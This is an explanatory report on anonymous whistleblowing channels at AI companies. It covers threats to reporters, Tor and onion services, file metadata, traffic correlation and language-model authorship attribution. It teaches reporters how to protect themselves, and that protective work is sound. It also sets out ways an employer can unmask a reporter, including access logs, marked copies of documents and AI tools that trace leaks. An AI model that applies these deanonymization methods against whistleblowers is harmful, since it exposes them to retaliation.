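# Whistleblowing channels at AI companies: anonymity, secure communication and data deletion

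## What an internal concern channel is and what threatens its users

A concern channel is a route that an organisation sets up for staff to report safety concerns or misconduct outside the normal management line. The companies that develop the most capable AI models run such channels, as do banks and other large employers. The reporter is the person who submits a concern, and a recipient is someone authorised to read the report and reply to it.

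The simplest channel is an email address that the legal or compliance department reads. It costs almost nothing, but every message shows the reporter's address unless they open a separate account. A phone hotline connects the reporter to a person who takes notes, or to a recording. A web portal offers a form, usually accepts files, and can carry messages back and forth. Many companies hire an outside vendor to run the hotline or portal and pass reports to recipients inside the company. Anthropic uses the vendor NAVEX for anonymous reports, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports staff at AI companies who want to raise concerns. With a vendor, reporters deal less directly with their employer, though the employer chooses and pays the vendor.

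Suppose an AI company's safety policy requires a particular test before every launch. After the company launches a model, one of its evaluators, whose job is to test models for dangerous abilities, looks for the test results and finds none, although the launch checklist marks the step as complete. The evaluator concludes that someone skipped the test, but could be wrong, since another team may have run it and filed the results elsewhere. Perhaps six people had reason to open both the checklist and the results folder.

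A report is confidential if the evaluator gives their name to a compliance officer who has a duty not to pass it on, and anonymous if nobody operating or receiving the channel can tell who wrote it. Confidentiality depends on the officer keeping the name secret, possibly for years and under pressure. With an anonymous report, the officer has no name to disclose. American securities law offers both. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Whistleblower Program 2021 Annual Report to Congress* (2021) explains that the law forbids the agency and its staff to disclose information that could reasonably reveal a whistleblower's identity, with certain exceptions. The law also lets a whistleblower file anonymously with the help of an attorney, who can know the name while the agency does not.

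Channels also differ in whether the recipient can reply. An unsigned letter is a one-way report. In the evaluator's case, a one-way report could easily lead to no action, because the recipient could not ask which model version and which test it referred to. If there were an innocent explanation, the recipient could not pass it on to the evaluator. A two-way anonymous channel lets the recipient and reporter exchange messages while the reporter stays anonymous. It typically does this by giving the reporter a receipt at submission, a secret number or phrase that lets them reopen the report without an account. But each further message is another chance for the reporter to accidentally reveal something identifying.

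### Why AI companies are a special case

Outsiders can experiment with a model once it is on sale, but they cannot see which tests the company ran beforehand, what the results were, or who argued for delay. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue that often only the people who helped create a model will have the information and expertise to identify its risks. Other industries have secrets too, but many have inspectors and long-settled safety rules, so a concealed hazard usually also violates a rule.

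Dangerous conduct at an AI company may not be clearly illegal. Bullock and Arnold describe a company whose internal evaluation finds that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks if someone makes some effort to get around its safeguards. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds protections that its staff think are easy to circumvent, releases the model and misrepresents the test results in public. A prosecutor might find a charge that fits after a disaster, but Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether the conduct would be illegal before one. This matters to employees because California's general whistleblower statute, which Bullock and Arnold call the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies, covered only disclosures about violations of law. They were writing in mid-2025, before California passed SB 53, which protects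 some reports of catastrophic risk.

Staff had made the same complaint a year earlier in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter published on 4 June 2024 by thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter objected that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were "not yet regulated". It also objected that broad confidentiality agreements left them free to speak only to the companies that might be at fault. Its second demand was a "verifiably anonymous process" for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

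OpenAI already had a round-the-clock anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, which it dates to April 2024. The company pointed to the hotline in its response to the letter, as Axios reported in *OpenAI insiders' call*. The letter's term "verifiably" sets a higher standard, but the letter does not define it. One signatory, Saunders, explains in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the principles should work without anyone having to trust the company. His example of a bad process is a phone line to a single board member who can tell which employee is calling and can keep an embarrassing concern quiet. In his example of a good process, an anonymous report goes simultaneously to every director, to a regulator if relevant, and to a technically qualified person at a government body with no regulatory power.

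An operator's claim that its line is anonymous is only a promise unless the reporter, or an expert the reporter trusts, can check that the operator cannot learn who is calling or writing. Published code and outside audits help, but neither proves what the server is running on the day of the report, and an outsider cannot tell whether a server keeps logs. A design that never sends identifying data off the reporter's device is easier to check because the reporter has the device.

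Zvi's round-up of reactions to the letter, *OpenAI #8*, quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form but thought this version would let safety staff disclose confidential material on their own judgement. He predicted that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that product teams there sought out her ethical objections, knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Achiam's objection applies mostly to the letter's fourth principle, which would protect people who go public after other processes have failed. Under the letter's terms, once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should raise concerns there first. So a company that fears public disclosure has its own reason to build a channel that staff will use.

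### Who could identify or harm the reporter

The evaluator's manager can try to identify the reporter without any technical access, by reading the report or hearing what it alleges and then asking who would have noticed the empty results folder. The people who could have written a report, given the available evidence, are its anonymity set. Here the set has about six members, and it shrinks if the report quotes a remark from a meeting that only two of them attended. Even a wrong guess can do damage, because the manager may punish a colleague who didn't write the report.

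IT and security staff have better evidence. The Applied Social Media Lab, a group at Harvard, points out that employers control the data, credentials and accounts that define people online. A company laptop may record which sites its user visited and which files they copied. Messages and files also carry metadata, which is data about them such as the time, sender address, device or author field. An exported spreadsheet may contain the evaluator's username without showing it on the page.

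The recipient can leak a report, sometimes only to check the facts with the person it accuses. Recipients may also owe loyalty to someone other than the whistleblower. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, that company lawyers who receive complaints must act in the company's interest. If a vendor runs the channel, its employees may be able to read whatever its servers store, and anyone who breaks into those servers gets the same material.

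Finally, a litigant can use a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify. The Applied Social Media Lab gives the example of a journalist whom a court forces to reveal a source. A compliance officer who knows the evaluator's name could similarly be forced to reveal it, even after sincerely promising to keep it secret.

| Threat | Main safeguard |
|---|---|
| Manager who guesses | Leaving out details that few people know, so that the anonymity set stays large |
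| IT or security staff with device logs | A personal device, metadata removal, and Tor, a network that relays traffic through several computers so that the site visited does not learn the visitor's address |
| Recipient who leaks | Anonymity towards the recipient; few authorised readers |
| Vendor | End-to-end encryption, in which only the communicating people's devices, and not the server, can read the messages |
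| Intruder | End-to-end encryption; a receipt too long to guess; an inactivity timer, which deletes a conversation after a set period without activity |
| Litigant with a subpoena | Never collecting the reporter's identity; routine deletion, unless a legal hold (a duty to preserve records for litigation or an investigation) forbids it |

The safeguards do not substitute for one another. Even perfect encryption does not stop a manager from working out who sent a report when only six people could have written it, and a report kept vague to protect its author may still leave the author's name in a log if it is sent from a work laptop. Some safeguards also make a concern harder to investigate or prove. The details that would let a recipient find the missing test are often the ones that point to the evaluator, and the evaluator cannot later use a deleted conversation to prove that the company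 knew.

### What the retaliation figures measure

Two figures about internal reporting and retaliation circulate in advice to AI staff. AIWI's 2025 article reports that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers first reported internally, and that 95% of the retaliation cases "documented by the SEC" involve people who did so. Its 2026 article gives the second figure as over 90%. Together, the figures suggest that most whistleblowers start with the internal channel and that retaliation happens mainly to those who use it.

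The 75% comes from the SEC's 2021 report. The agency pays awards to people whose information leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million, and it paid 108 people that year. About 60% were current or former insiders of the organisation they reported. Of those insiders, more than 75% had either raised their concerns internally or *understood that a supervisor or compliance staff already knew* of the violations. That is roughly 45% of all recipients, and some of these may never have reported internally. The share also varies between years and can rest on very few people. In fiscal year 2019, seven of eight recipients had taken their concerns to the company (SEC, 2019). The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) does not give the share, so the popular figure still describes the 2021 recipients. The sample includes only people who eventually went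 to the government, so it leaves out those who had no reason to go further because their employers fixed the problem after an internal report.

The 90% figure comes from *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues. They collected published decisions from 2010 to 2018 in retaliation cases under two American financial laws, the Dodd-Frank Act and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and found 102 with a clear record of how the employee had reported. In 91% the employee alleged retaliation for reporting only internally, in 5% for reporting only to the government, and in 4% for doing both. In a smaller group of 19 cases, a ruling on the merits had found illegal retaliation, and 18 of those (95%) involved employees who had reported internally. AIWI's 95% figure probably comes from these 19 rulings rather than from a set of SEC records.

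Kohn and colleagues conclude that internal reporters face "higher rates of retaliation". Schweller (2024), in *Internal Whistleblowers Make up Over 90% of Corporate Retaliation Cases*, quotes Kohn, a whistleblower attorney who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, calling the rate disproportionate. But calculating a rate requires the number of people who reported by each route, which the court decisions do not include. If 91% of all reporters report internally and both routes are equally dangerous, 91% of the retaliation cases will come from internal reporters.

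Other assumptions give very different answers. Posner's *Are Most Whistleblowers Just Rogue Employees Out For a Buck?* cites a survey of 4,600 employees in which only 2% reported misconduct externally. If external reporters made up 2% of the total, the 102 decisions would imply that external reporting was nearly five times as risky per person as internal reporting. If they made up 25%, internal reporting would be more than three times as risky. Neither estimate is reliable, because the survey and the lawsuits cover different kinds of misconduct and most people who suffer retaliation never obtain a published ruling. The 90% figure therefore cannot show which route is riskier. Internal reporting may well be more dangerous, because an employer can hardly punish an employee for a tip to the government that it doesn't know about, and Kohn and colleagues suggest that the right to file anonymously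 has helped to protect external reporters.

Studies of famous cases have a different weakness, which is that their samples are probably unrepresentative. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. They found that 57–67% had suffered retaliation, with the range reflecting cases with missing information, and that only 13% had reported anonymously. They warn that the low anonymity figure probably reflects the sample, because a named whistleblower makes a better news story. The same caution applies to the retaliation figure, because a case is more likely to become notable if the whistleblower was sacked than if a manager welcomed the report.

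A 2011 survey of American workers does give a rate of retaliation. According to a summary by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, 45% of the workers had observed wrongdoing, 65% of those had reported it, and 22% of those who reported it said they had experienced retaliation. Of those who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, 46% gave fear of retaliation as a reason. Out of every 1,000 workers, about 64 reported wrongdoing and said they faced retaliation, while about 72 stayed silent at least partly from fear. These are workers' own accounts from every kind of industry, so they are weak evidence of the risk to an evaluator at an AI company in 2026. Calculating a comparable rate for AI staff would require the companies to count reports and follow up on what happened to the people who made them. When AIWI surveyed the field in December 2025, no AI company was publishing regular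 figures on how staff used its channel and what resulted.

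## Submitting a report without leaving network or device traces

Suppose the evaluator reports the missing test from the office, on a company laptop, by clicking a link in the company's policy. The submission passes through half a dozen systems before the recipient reads it, and most of them can keep a record.

A managed laptop runs software that the employer's IT department installs and controls. This software can record keystrokes and screens, so it can capture a report before it is encrypted. According to NDTV's *Meta To Stop Tracking Mouse Movements, Keystrokes Of Employees*, Meta began recording keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements in April 2026 to train AI models, and participation was mandatory for most staff. It suspended the programme in June because sensitive data, including private conversations, had become accessible across the company. Meta said it had no indication that employees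 had improperly accessed the data, and IBTimes UK's *Meta's Creepy Model Capability Program Unmasked* reported that it intended to restart the recording after fixing the fault. A concern typed on one of those laptops could have ended up in the same database. Monitoring data may also leave the employer. Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) reports that researchers logged 121 instances of nine monitoring products sending workers' data to outside companies.

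The company network can log which sites a laptop contacts, when it contacts them and how much data it sends. Using an internal link may create another record. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) links to the company's Integrity Line both at the vendor's public address and through an internal short link, "go/integrity". When someone clicks a short link of this kind, the browser first contacts a company server, which can log the click, often with a username, before redirecting the browser to the full address. Typing the public address avoids this redirect.

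If the reporting portal or the page leading to it requires single sign-on (one company login for many services), the company's identity system can record the username, the service and the time. The public web address of OpenAI's portal belongs to EQS Group, a compliance software company whose product is called Integrity Line. EQS Group's *The EQS Integrity Line whistleblowing hotline* describes single sign-on as a feature for caseworkers and administrators, and reporters need no account.

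Finally, the request reaches the vendor's web server. It includes an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, which the server needs in order to reply. It also carries details of the browser. Websites can combine such details, for example the installed fonts and plugins, into a "fingerprint" and use it to recognise the same browser later. EQS Group's *Give your people a safe way to speak up* promises that the company logs no IP addresses and takes no device fingerprints. The company's security page adds that a firewall in front of the application blocks further communication when it detects a suspicious pattern. To do that, the firewall presumably has to distinguish one visitor from another, at least briefly, so whether the promise holds also depends on the firewall's logging settings.

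In its policy, OpenAI assures anonymous reporters that it has "no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". That may well be accurate about what the vendor passes on, but the employer already has the records from the laptop, the office network and the short link, which never go through the vendor.

### Phone calls and voice recordings

OpenAI's Integrity Line also accepts reports by phone. A call from a company phone leaves the number dialed, time and duration in the company's phone records, and a call from a personal phone leaves the same details with the carrier. Withholding the caller's number hides it from the person who answers but not from the carrier, and in the United States the owner of a toll-free line can usually still obtain it.

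A recipient who has sat in meetings with the reporter may also recognise their voice. If a vendor's operator takes the call and writes notes, the company doesn't hear the voice. Software can do much the same. EQS Group, for example, advertises AI that transcribes voice reports. The vendor's system still has to process the original recording, though, so the reporter has to trust the vendor to protect or destroy it.

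GlobaLeaks, an open-source reporting platform that organisations can run themselves, disguises the reporter's voice in a spoken report before the recording leaves their device. GlobaLeaks' *Application security* explains that the browser splits the sound into frequency bands, measures how the loudness of each band rises and falls, and uses those measurements to control artificial tones and noise. These reproduce the words without the speaker's pitch. The browser also shifts the bands by uneven amounts to disguise the resonances of the speaker's vocal tract. This stops human listeners and simple voice-recognition software from identifying the speaker. GlobaLeaks claims only moderate protection against an attacker who knows the method, because the speaking rate and rhythm don't change. A written report avoids this problem, although writing style is also recognisable.

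### What TLS hides

TLS, the encryption that browsers use for "https" addresses, hides the text of a report, any attachments and the specific page visited from anyone watching the connection. It does not hide the IP addresses at either end, the time or the amount of data sent, and the site's name is usually visible too. If the network log shows that the evaluator's laptop sent three megabytes to the portal at 16:02, and a report with a three-megabyte attachment arrived at 16:03, someone who sees both records can link the evaluator to the report without decrypting anything. GlobaLeaks' *Threat model* acknowledges that an observer of encrypted traffic can tell reporters, recipients and administrators apart by their traffic patterns.

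An employer may be able to read even the content of a report sent from a managed laptop. Browsers accept a site's identity if an authority they trust has issued its certificate, and IT staff can add their own authority to the laptops they manage. A company server can then issue a substitute certificate for the reporting portal, decrypt the report, and encrypt it again before passing it on. GlobaLeaks acknowledges that someone able to re-issue certificates could eavesdrop in this way.

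### How Tor and an onion service work

Tor Browser sends its traffic through three relays and wraps it in a layer of encryption for each. Only the first relay receives the reporter's IP address, and it cannot read the destination. For an ordinary website, the third relay (the exit) reads the destination and makes the final connection, so the exit's address appears in the site's log instead of the reporter's.

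An onion service is a site that people can reach only through Tor, without an exit. Its address is a long string of letters and digits that encodes a public key, and the server holds the matching private key. The Tor Project, the organisation behind the software, describes the connection in steps:

1. The server connects to several relays through Tor and uses them as introduction points. These relays do not receive its IP address.
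2. The server lists the introduction points in a descriptor, signs the descriptor with its private key and uploads it, again through Tor, to a directory spread across the network.
3. The reporter enters the onion address. Tor Browser downloads the descriptor and checks the signature against the key in the address.
4. Tor Browser picks another relay as a rendezvous point and gives it a one-time secret.
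5. Through an introduction point, Tor Browser sends the server the secret and the location of the rendezvous point.
6. The server connects to the rendezvous point through Tor and presents the secret. If the secrets match, the relay passes encrypted messages between the two sides.

The finished connection runs through six relays, three picked by each side. The portal never receives the reporter's IP address, so it cannot log it or hand it over. The company's substitute certificate does not work here, because the browser checks the signature against the address itself. The reporter therefore needs to start with the right address. SecureDrop is an open-source submission system popular with newsrooms. *Before you submit*, its guide for sources, recommends comparing the address on the organisation's own page with the one in a public directory, and not submitting if they differ.

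The encryption ends at the server. Whether the operator can read the report after that depends on how the platform encrypts stored messages.

### Why the device and the network still matter

Tor hides which site someone visits, but it does not normally hide that they are using Tor. SecureDrop warns that anyone monitoring the network can detect Tor use, possibly long afterwards from logs. If six people could have written the report and only one of them connected to Tor on the afternoon it arrived, the company has a strong suspect. Tor can disguise its traffic with add-ons called pluggable transports, which GlobaLeaks recommends as a defense against traffic analysis, but they don't protect against monitoring software on the laptop. Tor Browser also leaves traces on the laptop showing that it was installed.

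The evaluator therefore needs both a personal device and a network that the employer does not run. A personal laptop on the office wifi still appears in the company's logs, and a managed laptop still records keystrokes at home. A personal phone with the employer's management software installed is not safe either. *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, describes the network's trial of Psst, a non-profit that offers tech workers a digital safe for information. The service "relentlessly" reminded users never to use a work device.

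SecureDrop goes further and tells sources not to use their home internet connection. For sensitive disclosures, such as those about government improprieties, it suggests buying a new computer with cash and using it in a busy café that the source does not normally visit. It also suggests Tails, an operating system designed to leave no traces on the computer. An evaluator worried mainly about a manager probably does not need all of these precautions, because a personal laptop at home keeps the submission out of the employer's logs. Using a café matters more if someone might obtain records from the internet provider, for instance through a court.

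### What the browser and the portal keep

A portal can also reduce the traces it creates itself. GlobaLeaks documents measures that each address a different way information can leak.

| Measure | Risk | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| No IP logging | Someone who obtains the server's logs traces the reporter's connection | A hosting or internet company may keep its own logs |
| No cookies or persistent browser storage for sessions | A cookie on the device links its user to the portal | The browser history may still show the visit |
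| One page address throughout | The history shows that the visitor opened a submission page | The history still shows the home page |
| A "no-store" instruction against caching | The browser or a proxy saves copies of pages from the report | The software has to obey the instruction |
| No third-party resources | An outside font or analytics supplier receives the visitor's IP address | Browser extensions and monitoring software still run |
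| No referrer | The next site receives the portal's address when the visitor follows a link | The network log still shows both connections |

GlobaLeaks says that the unchanging address makes a reporter look like someone just visiting the home page. How well this works depends on how many other people visit. The evaluator's visit proves little if forty employees open the page every day, but is damning if nobody else has opened it all month. Slides about GlobaLeaks from the 2013 e-privacy conference mention that Publeaks, a whistleblowing initiative, experimented with a collaborative way to "pollute" the logs of companies that monitor web traffic. A company could get the same effect by having every employee's browser load the portal's home page from time to time, although a large upload would still stand out.

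Small mistakes in reporting software can undo these measures. *Penetration Test Report* (Grönke and Bointon, 2022) describes two that a security firm found when it tested GlobaLeaks. The page title changed to include the word "Report" when someone viewed a report, and Firefox saved that title in its history with the date and time, even though the page address stayed the same. A software error could also trigger an email to the site's administrators containing details of the reporter's browser and text the reporter had entered. GlobaLeaks stopped changing the title in this way and removed the error emails.

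### Metadata in files and records of copying

AIWI's *The AI insider’s OpSec & Privacy Toolkit* lists identifying details that files can contain. A document may include the author's name, the name of the program that created it and the times of edits. A photo may include the coordinates where it was taken and the camera's serial number. Screenshots have no camera data, but they often show a username, open tabs or a clock, and many devices put the time in the file name.

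Metadata removal software finds the metadata fields in a file and deletes them or writes a new copy without them. AIWI recommends ExifTool and MAT2, which reporters can run on their own devices. It also suggests online PDF services, which is poor advice for a confidential document if the user has to upload it to another company. Some portals remove metadata themselves. EthicsPortal's *Security* describes a vendor's server that removes metadata before storing a file, using ExifTool for the formats it supports. This protects a reporter who forgets to remove the metadata, but the server still receives the original file, and the process doesn't blur a username visible in an image.

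GlobaLeaks leaves metadata in place by default because it considers metadata part of the original evidence. It advises recipients who share a document with outsiders to give them a printed copy. If the launch checklist's metadata showed that someone had marked the test complete an hour before the model was ready, that timestamp would be the best evidence in the report, but the same file might also contain the evaluator's username. A portal that keeps metadata should at least warn reporters, before they upload a file, that the recipient will be able to read its metadata.

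Software can't remove the records the company made when the evaluator obtained the file. Tech Worker Handbook's *When It’s Time to Take a Stand* warns that laptops log USB drives plugged into them, printers record document names with the user and time, and security tools may measure data moving on or off a device. It suggests photographing the screen with a personal phone instead of printing or copying the file. That avoids the print and USB records, but the document system may still have logged who opened the file.

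Investigators can also trace a report's source through its text. OpenAI's security staff reportedly feed news articles about the company into a special version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents, Slack and email. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the tool finds files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. The account comes from a single source cited by The Information, and it is unclear whether the method has caught anyone. The account concerns leaks to the press, but a search like this would work equally well on a passage that the evaluator had copied into a report.

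Copying evidence to a personal device can also break company rules. OpenAI's policy lists taking documents outside its IT system as theft, "unless protected by law". With an internal channel, the evaluator can often attach nothing and just give the location of the checklist and the results folder, since the recipient works for the company and can open them. But someone could change or delete the files before the recipient sees them.

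### Limiting abuse without identifying visitors

Anyone who can find an anonymous portal can flood it, either with junk reports that bury a real one or with so many requests that the server stops responding. Websites usually prevent this by limiting how much each IP address can do, but that works badly with Tor. Many people share an exit relay, so one abuser can use up the allowance for everyone on it, then switch to another relay and start again. An onion service doesn't receive its visitors' IP addresses. Its connections arrive from the server's own Tor software, so a per-address limit would treat all visitors as one person.

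GlobaLeaks nevertheless includes address limits among its defaults. It blocks new reports above these hourly thresholds:

| Scope | Reports per hour |
|---|---|
| Whole installation | 1,000 |
| One organisation's site | 10 |
| One IP address | 10 |
| One IP address on one organisation's site | 5 |

It delays other actions, such as uploading more than 30 attachments an hour to one report, instead of blocking them. Ten reports an hour is enough for an AI company on a normal day, but an attacker with two IP addresses could use up the site's allowance with ten junk reports. The evaluator's report would then fail until the limit reset. Administrators can change the thresholds. A limit per address also requires the server to keep addresses in some form while it counts, even if it never writes them to a log.

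Proof of work avoids the need for an address. The server sends the browser a token, and the browser has to find a number that gives the required kind of result when hashed with the token. Nobody can predict a hash function's output without running it, so the browser has to try numbers until one works. If the result must begin with *n* zero bits, this takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts on average, or roughly a thousand when *n* is 10. The server checks the answer with one calculation. The computation is trivial for someone filing a single report but adds up for someone opening thousands of sessions.

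GlobaLeaks requires proof of work for every session, and the browser has to keep solving puzzles to renew it. The puzzles use Argon2id, a hash function that takes memory as well as processing time, set to one pass over 1 MB. For stored passwords, GlobaLeaks uses 16 passes over 128 MB, about 2,000 times as much work per calculation. The lighter setting keeps the portal usable on an old phone, but an attacker with many computers can also solve the puzzles easily, so GlobaLeaks adds delays when a session exceeds five requests a second. The 2022 testers found that adding a few characters to a request's address bypassed the token check, a fault GlobaLeaks has since fixed.

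A CAPTCHA run by another company would stop some automated abuse but would usually send each visitor's IP address to that company. Putting a protective server in front of the portal creates a similar problem, and GlobaLeaks discourages it.

### Whether to require Tor

Tor makes reporting less convenient. *How to*, a Tor guide from the American digital-rights group EFF, warns that browsing is much slower and that some websites may not work. It adds that Tor Browser protects only browsing done inside it, and that logging in to a site still identifies the user. Exposing the Invisible, a guide for investigators, calls Tor "easier than you might think" and considers it unlikely to hurt anyone where it is legal. The second claim is too optimistic for someone using Tor in their employer's office.

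Switching to a personal device on another network takes less effort than learning Tor and removes most of what the employer can record. Tor adds protection against the vendor, an intruder on the vendor's servers and a court order for the vendor's logs. This extra protection is small if the vendor keeps no IP addresses, but the reporter cannot check the logs and, with Tor, does not need to. Using Tor therefore comes much closer to the "verifiably anonymous process" that the 2024 open letter demanded.

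GlobaLeaks calls reporters anonymous only if they use Tor Browser and follow its safety advice. It calls those who use an ordinary browser "confidential", because third parties might log their IP addresses. It suggests Tor for corporate compliance but accepts ordinary browsers for some lower-risk citizen media projects, to "lower the entry barrier". Operators can make Tor compulsory.

Requiring Tor could backfire at an AI company. SecureDrop's *Threat Model* assumes that the source obtains authentic copies of the software and follows the guidelines, but a hurried evaluator might install Tor Browser on a work laptop or give up on reporting. Offering both an onion address and an ordinary web address is probably better, provided that the policy announcing the channel tells staff to use a personal device away from the company network. A warning that appears only on the portal comes too late,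 because the company's network may already have logged the visit.

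## How the content of a report can identify its author

Suppose the evaluator submits the report from a personal laptop through Tor, so neither the company nor the vendor has a technical record of who sent it. The evaluator alleges that the launch checklist marks a cyberattack test as complete although the results folder is empty. The evaluator also describes objecting when the launch lead told a meeting that the results were fine. From this account alone, the manager can tell that the author attended the meeting and objected.

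### Counting the possible authors

In a larger version of the evaluator's case, 400 people work on the model. Sixty of them can open the test results, nine of those attended the launch meeting, and three of the nine objected. As the report reveals each of these facts about its author, the anonymity set shrinks from 400 people to 3.

Information theory measures this loss in bits. One bit halves the set, and cutting it from *N* people to *n* reveals log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/*n*) bits.

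| What the report reveals about its author | Possible authors left | Bits revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Works on the model | 400 | – |
| Could open the test results | 60 | 2.74 |
| Attended the launch meeting | 9 | 2.74 |
| Objected at the meeting | 3 | 1.58 |

The total is about 7.1 bits, and picking out one person from 400 takes 8.6 bits. That leaves about three people who could be the evaluator, so a manager who guesses at random among them has a one-in-three chance of being right.

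The objection reveals more than any other detail, although access and attendance rank highest when the details are counted in this order, at 2.74 bits each. All three objectors were at the meeting and had access to the results, so "I objected at the launch meeting" by itself narrows the set from 400 to 3. Deleting the objection restores the set to nine, and also deleting every mention of the meeting restores it to sixty. Deleting the launch lead's remark but keeping the objection does not enlarge the set.

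This calculation treats everyone in the set as equally likely to be the author, which a manager rarely does. If one of the three has kept complaining since the launch, the manager might put the odds at 80% for that person and 10% for each of the others. That leaves about 0.9 bits of uncertainty, less than the 1 bit left by two equally likely suspects. An evaluator who has already asked the manager about the missing test would similarly draw more suspicion than the others. The author may also be someone outside the manager's set, since an objector may have described the meeting to a colleague who then wrote the report.

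### Access logs and marked copies

Sixty people could open the results folder, but probably far fewer did. OpenAI's *U.S. and Canada Privacy Policy for Employees, Applicants, Contractors, and Guests* (2023) lists work emails, use of company systems and software, device activity and building entry among the data the company collects. Its stated purposes include workplace investigations and "countering loss of company data". OpenAI may have replaced the policy since, but most large employers keep records of this kind.

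Suppose the logs show that only five people opened both the folder and the checklist in the month before the report. The set falls from 60 to 5, which removes another 3.6 bits of anonymity, even though the evaluator wrote nothing about the meeting. Access times can narrow the set further, for instance if one of the five opened the folder repeatedly on the evening before the report arrived. Logs are still weak proof of authorship, because they omit anyone who saw the empty folder on a colleague's shared screen and include people who opened it for routine work.

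A company can also give each reader a slightly different copy of a document. For example, it might vary which of two synonyms appears in one sentence and whether one or two spaces follow another. Six such choices produce 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 versions, enough to give each of sixty readers their own. If a report attaches the document or quotes all six passages, the company can then identify whose copy it came from. Retyping the text removes the extra spaces but not the synonyms. Paraphrasing removes both but may preserve a number that differs between copies. Giving only the document's location avoids this problem too.

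### Identifying an author from the writing

Authorship attribution means using a text to work out who wrote it. Traditional methods count features that writers rarely control, such as function words, punctuation and short letter sequences, and compare the counts with those in samples from each suspect. These methods work best on long texts. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) puts the length needed for high confidence at around 10,000 words, far more than most people would write in a report.

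Language models can identify some authors from a short passage. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper (2026) describes giving 125 words of an unpublished column to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The model named her as the likeliest author, and did so again for a school progress report and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. Piper is a journalist who has published a great deal. When she tried messages from a friend who had published little, the model got the author wrong but named two of the friend's close friends, who used the same chat channel. A similar error at a company could put the blame on a whistleblower's well-published colleague.

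In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave AI models one text at a time and asked who had written it. The models had no web access and no list of candidates. The largest set was 15,136 confidential reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. For texts published too recently to be in its training data, it was right 87% of the time when it stated a confidence of at least 25%.

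Accuracy depended heavily on how familiar the model was with the person. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It had correctly identified who wrote 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. The model also did better on longer texts, identifying who wrote 14% of the stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though each group had only about 30 stories.

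In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) removed the names from 298 signed peer reviews and had a program rank papers by how likely each was to be the reviewer's own. The median pool was 414 papers, close to the size of the 400-person team. The program compared each review with each paper's summary and with its author's replies to other reviewers. It ranked the right paper first for 35% of reviews and in the top ten for 63%, compared with 0.5% and 5% for random ranking. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the final ranking, the right paper came first for 56% of reviews. On average, a review's subject matter provided 1.12 bits of information about the reviewer's identity, and its style provided 0.43.

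Tests with five candidates are closer to the situation of a manager who has already used the facts in a report to rule people out. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models the title and abstract of a paper and five possible authors. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, ranked the true author first 42% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Twenty graduate researchers scored 11%, which is worse than guessing and makes them a poor baseline. When the five candidates worked on very similar topics, the models did no better than chance. Their shortlists averaged 2.78 names and included the true author 51% of the time, compared with 56% for random shortlists of that size.

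Other experiments matched people by what they revealed about their lives and work. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that tried to link 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the forum Hacker News, choosing from about 89,000 candidates. The system found 45% of the matches when set so that 99% of its guesses were right. These people had publicly linked their two accounts, so they were probably easier to find than someone trying to hide, and the system could use their whole posting history. A harder test used single interviews with 33 scientists about their work. An AI agent with web search identified nine of them correctly and two wrongly, and gave no name for the rest.

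### Whether these methods would work on a workplace report

None of these experiments used a workplace report. A 200-word report offers less evidence than most of the texts tested, and the suspects share a subject and its jargon. Gloire and Mitra's models did no better than chance in that situation. But there are few suspects, and the employer has much better writing samples than any outsider. An evaluator who has never published anything may still have written thousands of messages at work. A tool like the one The Decoder described, which OpenAI reportedly uses to trace leaks, could gather samples from every suspect.

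*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) shows how samples of a person's earlier writing can help identify them. The study matched anonymous chatbot conversations with earlier ones by known users. Among roughly 30 programmers whose earlier conversations were available, the method linked at least one new conversation to the right person for 50–75%, at a setting that wrongly matched 10% of people outside the group. The programming conversations were short, with a median of 58 words. In pools of 500 to 1,500 general users, the method succeeded for at most about 10%. Programmers often return to the same project, so some of their matches probably came from the topic.

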